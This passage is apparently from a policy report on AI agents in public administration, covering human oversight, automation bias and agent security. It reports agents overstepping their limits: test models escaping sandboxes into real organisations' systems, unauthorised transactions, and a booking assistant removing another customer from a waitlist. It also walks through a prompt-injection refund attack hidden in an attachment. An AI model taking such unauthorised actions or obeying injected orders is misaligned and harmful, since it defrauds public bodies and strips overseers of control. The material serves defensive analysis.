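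If the software immediately grants 700 of 1,000 claims, officers may assume that something is wrong with the other 300, though many may only have unusual documents. The office could reduce this bias against the remaining claimants by mixing in some claims that the software would have granted, without telling the officers which they are.

The legal argument about who holds the power to decide still applies to decisions that grant a claim. An unlawful delegation doesn't become lawful because the claimant likes the result, although a claimant who has been paid in full has little reason to sue.

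### What would enforce the line

An engineer can turn an advisory system into an agent with very little work. They can use a predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, pick the one most likely to succeed, and connect that choice to a payment system. A LawZero research page lists goals and affordances (the actions open to a system) among the things agency depends on, and here the engineer supplies both.

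Bengio accepted the point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He now plans to build an agent from his predictor, with similar safety guarantees. He therefore treats non-agentic AI as a first stage, so governments that want software to remain advisory permanently can't rely on his design to ensure that.

Governments could use access controls to keep AI advisory. A payment system can reject every order that lacks a digital signature from a key held by an authorised official. This is easier to check than most safeguards for agents, because an auditor only has to establish whether any program can send a payment without that signature. It also makes a change of policy easier to see. An agent's spending limit can rise in small steps, but giving software its first power to pay is a single decision, which a legislature could reserve for itself. However, a signature requirement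 cannot stop an official from signing whatever appears on her screen without checking it.

Law can support these controls. A court may find a decision invalid if the body that automated it had no power to do so. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and this right applies to some public bodies. *The right to human decision*, a conference paper, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a person, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether, which is the only one of the three that would keep software advisory for everyone.

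The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and the UAE among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. If that right only lets people contest decisions afterwards, the UAE can endorse it while handing half its government to AI agents. Budgets will push other governments to do the same. An office that has bought an advisory system has already paid for most of one that acts, and Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

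### If software made far fewer mistakes

Some of these arguments would disappear if agents improved enough. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' case is that models invent facts and behave inconsistently, although they also want people to keep some control however capable AI becomes. Bengio would accept agents with strong guarantees about their goals, which is a harder test than accuracy. Legislators could remove the legal obstacle by authorising machine decisions, even if the machines performed badly.

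Pasquale would still demand a person who thinks about the case, because in his view AI only simulates understanding and has no experience of what a refusal does to someone. A hearing before another human being would still have value, and the moral argument about killing would still apply. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact may fade as people get used to machines. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese predicts that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

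Honouring these values could mean many more mistakes. Suppose officials get 5 per cent of 100,000 claims wrong and an agent gets 0.5 per cent wrong. If officials decided every claim, there would be 5,000 mistakes instead of 500. If one claimant in ten opted for an official, there would be 950, and the additional mistakes would fall on people who had chosen to accept that risk. An opt-out would therefore preserve much of what the lawyers value while adding far fewer mistakes, provided that it was free and did not mean a much longer wait. A person targeted by a weapon cannot opt out, so the case for a permanent ban is strongest for weapons.

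## Does human approval keep people in charge?

Being free to choose between an official and a machine matters little if the official signs whatever the machine proposes. All three views on how much authority software should have rely on people to check it at some point. If those people rarely catch mistakes, the views differ much less in practice than in theory.

Before governments began trying AI agents, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can then do harm, because an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm believing that an official will catch its errors, and may escape blame when nobody does. Later experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers, though the results vary widely with the reviewers' expertise, the task and what they see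 on the screen.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Most experiments test only the first.

Reviewers are more likely to let a mistake stand if correcting it takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took more effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A payment screen that asks for one click to approve and a written explanation to reject would therefore encourage reviewers to approve.

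Experts make these mistakes too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when they had been right alone and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 65 per cent of the time. They resisted 92 per cent of wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of wrong advice with one. They also accepted more good advice when it had a citation, so they seem to have treated citations as a sign of quality whether or not the advice was right. An agent could mislead a housing officer in the same way by quoting the £1,200 rent from the tenancy agreement, which is accurate but covers the whole flat.

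Training may help people reject wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent, counting trials where the advice was right as well as those where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

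The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that the 45 per cent includes people who were right from the start.

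Experienced officials may be less prone to automation bias than the volunteers in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias. Another five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to be careful with a task that didn't matter to them.

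### Approval fatigue

Even a careful reviewer can tire and start approving by reflex when an agent asks for permission too often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this approval fatigue.

The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, which sells AI agents. In August 2026, it made an automated check the default in Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in place of asking users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured. They stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after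 50 or more requests.

The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Adding the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed. However, the testers were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. An official who might have to explain a wrong payment to a tenant would have more reason to check carefully.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections may be a matter of taste, but the users are evidently reading the plans.

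Users also change how they supervise AI as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, though it is unclear how many problems they missed.

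Turning approvals off can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

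### What the reviewer can see

An action can look harmless even though earlier steps make it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file to a company's auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name. But the user said to send only summary totals, and the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

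In one experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request let through 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps let through 32.5 per cent. Another group saw the same information arranged to explain what the action would lead to, and let through 24.2 per cent. The difference between the last two groups could be chance, so the benefit came mainly from giving people more information. Volunteers who saw the explanation took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 for those who saw the ordinary request, and refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests, compared with 8 per cent.

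Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of errands. An AI agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones.

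### How many reviewers it would take

An agency's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 1 per cent of them, or 100, wrong. Checking each action for two minutes takes about 333 hours a day. At seven hours of checking per reviewer, the agency needs 48 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 40 wrong actions still go ahead every day, and the agency spends about five and a half hours of staff time on each error it catches.

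The experiments suggest very different numbers of remaining errors.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad actions among those reviewed | Share stopped | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | 86 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 45% | 55 |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 members of the public | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 40 |
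| Hossain and colleagues, consequences explained | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 | 75.8% | 24 |

Sixty per cent may therefore be optimistic. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command per session, a rate closer to that of an agent that is wrong once in 100 actions, and they stopped bad commands far less often than the other groups did. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the rarity of bad commands caused the difference.

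Reviewers also refuse correct actions. If they refused 8 per cent of the 9,900 correct actions, as the volunteers with the ordinary request did, they would hold up about 800 a day, eight times the number of errors. Officials would probably refuse fewer, because they would see far fewer bad requests than the volunteers did.

Checking a random 5 per cent sample takes much less work. The 500 actions would take about 17 hours, so two or three reviewers could check them. The sample would contain about five errors and the reviewers would find three, leaving 97 of the day's 100 errors in place. Three errors are too few to give a precise error rate for one day. But over 20 working days the reviewers would find about 60, and managers could then estimate the agent's true error rate at between roughly 0.75 and 1.25 per cent, provided they knew that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors. Managers can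 measure that catch rate by planting known errors among the cases. A sample would also reveal a sudden rise in errors.

Two US officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop at a Washington conference in October 2026, Will reports. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called the practice "untenable". He wants agents to "do the work, and then report back to us". He would give them minimal permissions and let them run without a person only at agencies that had analysed their risks and networks. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping people in the loop because of the threat that AI poses to security. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the person who hands it over remains responsible.

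The staffing calculation supports Rojas's argument, since few departments could find 48 reviewers for one agent. Responsibility stays with the agency, as Phogat says, but its reviewers may still miss errors. Rojas's safeguards, minimal permissions and network monitoring, can limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but they wouldn't reveal that a £900 housing award should have been £300, because the agent has permission to pay it. His department would still need people to decide a sample of cases again.

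### How offices organise approval

Many public bodies would have to change their routines to check an agent continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which can veto a project. These units get involved at points such as when a project starts, takes in a new kind of data or gains a feature, and oversight mostly stops after they approve it. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would overwhelm units that work this way.

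Schmitz and colleagues would therefore give more of the oversight to the departments that use the agents, with some central control. That could be hard on staff, since the officials said that colleagues with heavy workloads already see checking imperfect software as another burden. Some project teams also cut back their plans before showing them to a compliance unit. Six officials can't represent German government, let alone other governments. All six came from an AI course that Schmitz helped run, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues.

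### When a score counts as a decision

An agency might argue that its software only prepares decisions, because an official signs each one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument in its SCHUFA ruling, *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

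The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the difficult question in the SCHUFA case was whether a credit score is itself a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that the limits on fully automated decisions in EU data protection law cover refusals of credit.

The CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score already had a significant effect on the applicant. A narrower reading would also have left her without an explanation, because SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have had to give one and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The law prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them with safeguards,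 or the person explicitly consents.

A housing office that bought fraud scores and refused nearly everyone with a bad one could be in the same position, even if an officer signed every refusal. But the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its reasoning about the gap in protection concerned a case with three parties, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an office that runs its own software. Approval figures alone can't show whether officers really decide, so an office would need other evidence that they do, such as their notes or the mistakes they had caught.

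The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly, but requires little. Under Article 14, companies that provide high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. It is the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Reviewers who are aware of the bias may still not be able to resist it, particularly after many hours of approvals.

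### Alternatives to approving everything

An agency that can't check every action well can choose which ones to check, or move the human decision to another point in the process. The table compares the main options for the agent that makes 100 errors a day, assuming that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors they see.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Errors stopped before they take effect |
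|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 48 | 60 |
| Check a random 5% before they take effect | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Approve only irreversible actions, if there are 80 a day | 2 | Fewer than 1, but among the most harmful |
| Allow time for a veto | Enough to handle objections | Depends on who objects |
| Approve rules in advance | None for individual actions | Only those the rules anticipate |

The figure of 80 comes from Anthropic's study of agents built on its models, which classed 0.8 per cent of nearly a million tool calls as apparently irreversible. Two people could spend ten minutes on each of 80 actions. But about half of those tool calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's own model classified them. A benefits agency sends far more payments and legal notices. If a fifth of its agent's actions were hard to reverse, spending ten minutes on each would again require 48 reviewers.

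If reviewers had few enough cases, they could work in ways that make rubber-stamping harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, such as having reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the software's, requiring them to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing some of the cases where they agree. Reviewing all 10,000 actions this way, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 240 people.

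A veto period lets an action go ahead unless someone objects in time, as with the 24-hour hold on refunds. If the only person who can object is an overworked official, her silence may mean that she never looked. The veto works better when the person who can object has a stake in the result. A tenant who receives two weeks' notice that the office plans to stop her benefit has a strong reason to point out that her back pay was for earlier months. A tenant who is about to receive £600 too much has less reason to complain. Some people also won't understand the letter or will be in hospital when it arrives.

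Approving rules in advance spares people the tiring repetition of approving each action, but they may put off deciding. In Yan's experiment, another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked them about, compared with 40 per cent among participants who had to approve every action. Overall, they blocked only about 40 per cent of the agent's overreach, although the "never" rules blocked everything they covered. An agency could get more from this method by setting most kinds of action to "allow" or "never" and few to "ask".

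The person who approves a rule also needs to know its weaknesses. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that doubts and assumptions can disappear as an analysis passes through summaries and briefings to the person who authorises it, even if nobody makes an obvious error. For example, testers might note that an agent has only handled tenants who live alone, but the director might read only that it passed its tests. Hill's argument is theoretical and has no data to support it yet.

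These arrangements work better together. Dayos combines several of them in its IT support by forbidding some actions, requiring approval for others and auditing a sample of the rest. Such audits can reveal actions that an office has put in the wrong category. On the evidence so far, combining these arrangements is a better use of reviewers than asking them to approve everything.

### A trial that could settle it

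None of these experiments followed officials who reviewed an agent's real cases for months. A trial could randomly assign benefits officers to approve every action, check a sample, approve only the irreversible actions, or decide claims without the agent. It should assign officers rather than claims. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that seeing an algorithm's advice on some cases can affect how a judge decides others, and that assigning cases in the wrong way can make the algorithm's effect look smaller than it is.

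The organisers would plant errors at a realistic rate and intercept any that an officer approved before they reached a claimant. Distinguishing a 60 per cent detection rate from a 50 per cent one takes nearly 400 planted errors in each group, and more if officers differ greatly. An officer who spends two minutes on each action reviews 210 a day. If one action in 200 were a planted error, 40 officers would see 400 planted errors in about two weeks. The trial should still last at least six months, because the officers may be much less alert by then.

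Planted errors only cover mistakes that the organisers thought of, so specialists should also re-decide a random sample of claims from every group, without knowing which group each claim came from. The organisers should measure wrong payments, wrongful refusals, waiting times and staff hours, and run an automated check on the same claims. If officers caught few errors that the check missed, the agency could move most of the officers to appeals and difficult cases. If officers were still catching many such errors after six months, the agency would have good reason to pay for the 48 reviewers.

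## Can software with government powers be secured?

The planted errors in such a trial would resemble an agent's accidental mistakes. An attacker looks for a mistake that benefits him and triggers it repeatedly for as long as it works, so an agent with a low error rate can still be easy to steal from.

An attacker who deceives an AI agent can use the powers that come with its credentials. He needs no password, because the agent already has one and the payment system is set up to accept its orders. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. If the attacker deceives an advisory system instead, he still has to get an official to act on its bad recommendation.

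The best-known way to attack an AI agent is prompt injection, which hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. Public offices are especially exposed because they have to accept documents from almost anyone. A benefits office can't ignore a claim the way a company can ignore a stranger's email.

### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. They sort the risks of agentic AI into five groups.

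| Risk group | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up | A support agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker takes over one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a harmful way, or obeys a malicious request | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
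| Structure | A fault in one agent or tool spreads to others | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the error |

The agencies illustrate the first group with an invented organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, managers give it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and they never review its permissions again. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look normal because every change is made under the agent's identity.

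To help expose this attack, a log would have to record where each instruction came from, as well as the actions taken. A log of actions alone, even one that nobody could alter, would have accurately listed each payment under a trusted agent's name and shown nothing wrong.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out most work on benefits, since nearly every claim contains details of someone's income, home or health. But they also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring a person's approval and agreement among several agents. They want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend widening an agent's autonomy in phases and reducing it again after failures.

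The advice therefore fits the view that governments should proceed step by step, from a very low starting point. Until standards and tests mature, the agencies would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is needed at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

### A refund hidden in an attachment

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces a hypothetical attack through a chain of agents. In the example, an Indian state's revenue department uses three agents to handle complaints about land records, supervised by a tahsildar, a local revenue official. The first reads each complaint and its attachments. The second looks up the land record and drafts a response. The third updates the record, sends the notice and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees.

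A citizen attaches a scanned document with text that the model can read but people can't see. The text says that the matter has been settled in the citizen's favour and orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The intake agent includes this in an accurate summary. The department agent treats the summary as part of the official file and requests the refund, which the action agent has the power to pay. No component has malfunctioned, but the claim looks more official each time an agent passes it on.

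The book's controls would interrupt the attack at each stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The hidden order enters the summary | An agent without powers reads outside material first, and a label showing its origin stays with the text | The next agent receives the order marked as a citizen's document |
| Department agent | The order becomes a request for payment | An agent can pass on only powers it holds itself | The system removes the payment from the request and logs the attempt |
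| Action agent | It pays because another agent asked | A separate program checks this agent's own permissions and holds irreversible payments for a person | An official sees the request before any money moves |

The label is the weakest of the three controls if it relies on the department agent's model to take it into account. A fixed rule that refuses any payment ordered in an attachment would be firmer. The second control is the most dependable because nobody has to recognise the attack. The department agent never had the power to pay, so it can't pass that power on.

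That protection also blocks genuine refunds. In the book's corrected design, no agent below the tahsildar can pay, so an official has to make every refund. A department that wanted to keep automatic refunds could instead require independent proof, such as an entry in the fee ledger showing that the citizen had overpaid.

A single attachment can also do lasting harm if the intake agent stores what it reads. A false note that a certain kind of refund needs no review could affect every later complaint involving that kind of refund. Stored notes therefore need the same labels as messages, and someone has to audit them.

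The book also calculates how the danger grows with the length of the chain. If each of *k* handovers has a probability *ε* of requesting more authority than the sending agent holds, the probability that the final action exceeds the original authority is

1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*

With *ε* at 8 per cent, this is 22 per cent after three handovers and 49 per cent after eight. If the system refuses 95 per cent of excessive requests at each handover, the figure for eight handovers falls to 3.2 per cent. A final check that stops 90 per cent of the remainder lowers it to 0.3 per cent. The checks therefore lower the figure far more than cutting the chain from eight handovers to three.

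These probabilities are illustrative, and the formula treats the handovers as independent. In a real attack, the same hidden sentence passes through all of them, so wording that gets past one check may well get past the next.

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested and on models from several companies.

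Newer models resist attacks better than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Attackers who were allowed 15 attempts at each scenario had an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the success rate for single attempts fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result then recorded on a Gray Swan benchmark.

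An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the number of attempts and the kind of task as on the model. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated ordinary screens, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 17.8 per cent of the time and at least once within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, attackers would have reached 78.6 per cent after eight. Some scenarios must therefore have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly, and the average does not show which.

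The difference between settings matters for governments that plan to put agents on top of old systems, as the State Department does, because agents may be able to use those systems only through their screens.

A patient attacker can succeed even when each attempt has a very low success rate. Suppose he submits 1,000 different poisoned claims, each with a 0.21 per cent chance of success. He can expect about two successes, and if the attempts are independent, he has an 88 per cent chance of at least one. He can then reuse the version that worked until somebody notices.

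Developers defend agents partly by training them on attacks. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to training against an automated attacker. But more examples don't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so a supplier that advertises a million test attacks should also say how many kinds there were.

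Another defence, called CaMeL, changes the program around the model. It separates the user's instructions from outside data. The instructions determine the agent's steps, and CaMeL enforces rules on what the agent may do with the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch, 2026) showed that a chain of agents can remain vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each one. Data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next as a trusted instruction, which is also how the land-records attack works. The paper's version of CaMeL carries instructions and data between agents in separate channels.

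| Protection for a chain of agents | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Separate channels between agents as well | 0.0% |

Separate channels make agents somewhat less useful. On another benchmark, agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with individual protection, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026). The researchers measured the 0% attack success rate on a benchmark they built themselves, and their own attack on the earlier design shows that a design with a good score can still fail against a new kind of attack. Separating instructions from data also doesn't detect false information. A forged tenancy agreement with an inflated rent contains no instructions, so it would pass through as ordinary data.

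### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to mislead it. OpenAI tested this in realistic workplace software, using vague instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, when instructed to ask before risky actions | 7.4% | 4.3% |

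OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so an office should expect lower failure rates in ordinary work. The instructions cut the older model's rate by four-fifths but the newer model's by only about a third. They didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 per cent of cases without them and 4.5 per cent with them. An office needs limits in the payment system itself to prevent the remaining unauthorised payments. Astra took no destructive actions in these tests, but OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove a model reliable elsewhere.

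Several incidents in 2026 reached real organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. They did this to complete their assigned task, and no outsider directed them. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident doesn't show how often a deployed agent would do the same.

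The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The company later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

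That error makes the model's conduct easier to understand. But Anthropic had a record of the January incident and did not identify it until August, which should concern any office that relies on logs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar problem in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

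A smaller case from Australia is closer to ordinary government work. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal.

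A housing agent told to find a family a home by Friday could likewise change another family's place on the list. That family would have no dealings with the agent and might never learn why they were still waiting. The gym's system was also at fault, because it let a customer's assistant change someone else's place. Government websites will have to prevent such changes too as more citizens use their own agents.

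Defences against prompt injection would not have helped in these cases, because there was no hostile text to detect. Limits on an agent's credentials work whether or not an attacker caused the agent to exceed its authority, so they deserve priority.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government can secure its own systems and still depend on a model it doesn't control. *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a 2025 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warned that agents rely on proprietary designs governed by "a handful of private firms". FedAI's partners include several large American technology companies, and GOV.UK's assistant uses Anthropic's Claude.

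A supplier's government can cut off access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' documentation, reports that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The page doesn't give the directive's terms or the length of the suspension. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that a successor to Fable 5 was available for general use by September.

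In the earlier example of a benefits office, the agent settled half the hard claims and saved 400 hours of work a week. If managers had since cut the staff to match and the agent stopped for three weeks, 1,200 hours of work would pile up, and nobody would have spare time to clear it. These would be the hard claims, which temporary workers are least able to decide. To keep working without its supplier, the office would have to retain some of the trained staff that the agent was meant to replace.

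A second supplier would help if service were interrupted, but it would help less against an attack, because some attacks work on several companies' models. The replacement model may also be less secure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. Other governments would want to repeat the test, because CAISI was comparing its own country's products with a rival's.

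Departments that share a supplier are also exposed to the same attacks on a model's training. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists model poisoning, in which an attacker sabotages a model while its developer is training it. If ten departments use the same poisoned model, limits on one department's agent protect only that department.

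### Agents as defenders

Supporters of adoption reply that agents also make governments safer. In the same notice that described the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate said it expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. Newer models are also improving. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's latest model finds more software flaws and is less inclined to leave its test environment.

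The reply is persuasive for security work, but much of that work needs little authority. An agent can search a department's code for flaws with read-only access and leave the repairs to engineers. Success at this would be a reason to use the agent as an adviser, but it would be little evidence about whether an agent should pay benefits.

The argument for letting a defending agent act is speed. Attackers, including states, can use agents too, and an intrusion at three in the morning may spread before anyone is awake to approve a response. An agent could reasonably disconnect one office computer for ten minutes on its own, because that is easy to reverse, but the same reasoning does not extend to disconnecting a hospital's records system.

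Defending agents can also become confused deputies, and broad access makes them attractive targets. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has write access to every company device. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, although the employee has no authority to delete anything.

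### Evidence that would justify wider access

Better evidence would help both those who want faster adoption and those who resist it. The America First Policy Institute, which favours using AI agents, blames slow adoption in US agencies partly on a risk-averse culture and partly on security fears. It quotes CAISI's view that such concerns "hinder adoption today".

CAISI's early experiments suggest how to gather that evidence. NIST recommends using attackers who adapt to each new defence, repeating the attacks, and reporting results separately for each task. An office should test its whole system this way, including the tools, permissions and staff, because a supplier's score covers only the model. Independent testers should run the trial. They should also give the agent vague but honest instructions to see whether it exceeds its authority when no one is attacking it.

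Test results are less reassuring about attacks than about ordinary mistakes. By the rule used earlier, 3,000 failed attacks would suggest a success rate below 0.1 per cent, but only for attackers like the testers. The estimate doesn't cover a criminal with a new method, so the office also needs to know what happens when an attack succeeds.

An office could give testers complete control of its agent in a copy of its systems and measure how much harm they do before staff stop them. With the €10,000 daily cap and 24-hour hold described earlier, a hijacked refund agent could pay out at most €10,000 by the end of the second day. Many offices could accept that loss in return for faster refunds, even if prompt injection still worked occasionally.

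A hijacked pensions agent could stop thousands of payments in an hour, and some pensioners would miss their rent before staff restored the money. An office should give an agent the power to stop payments only if a separate system confirms the reason for each stoppage and testers with full control of the agent can't get past that system.

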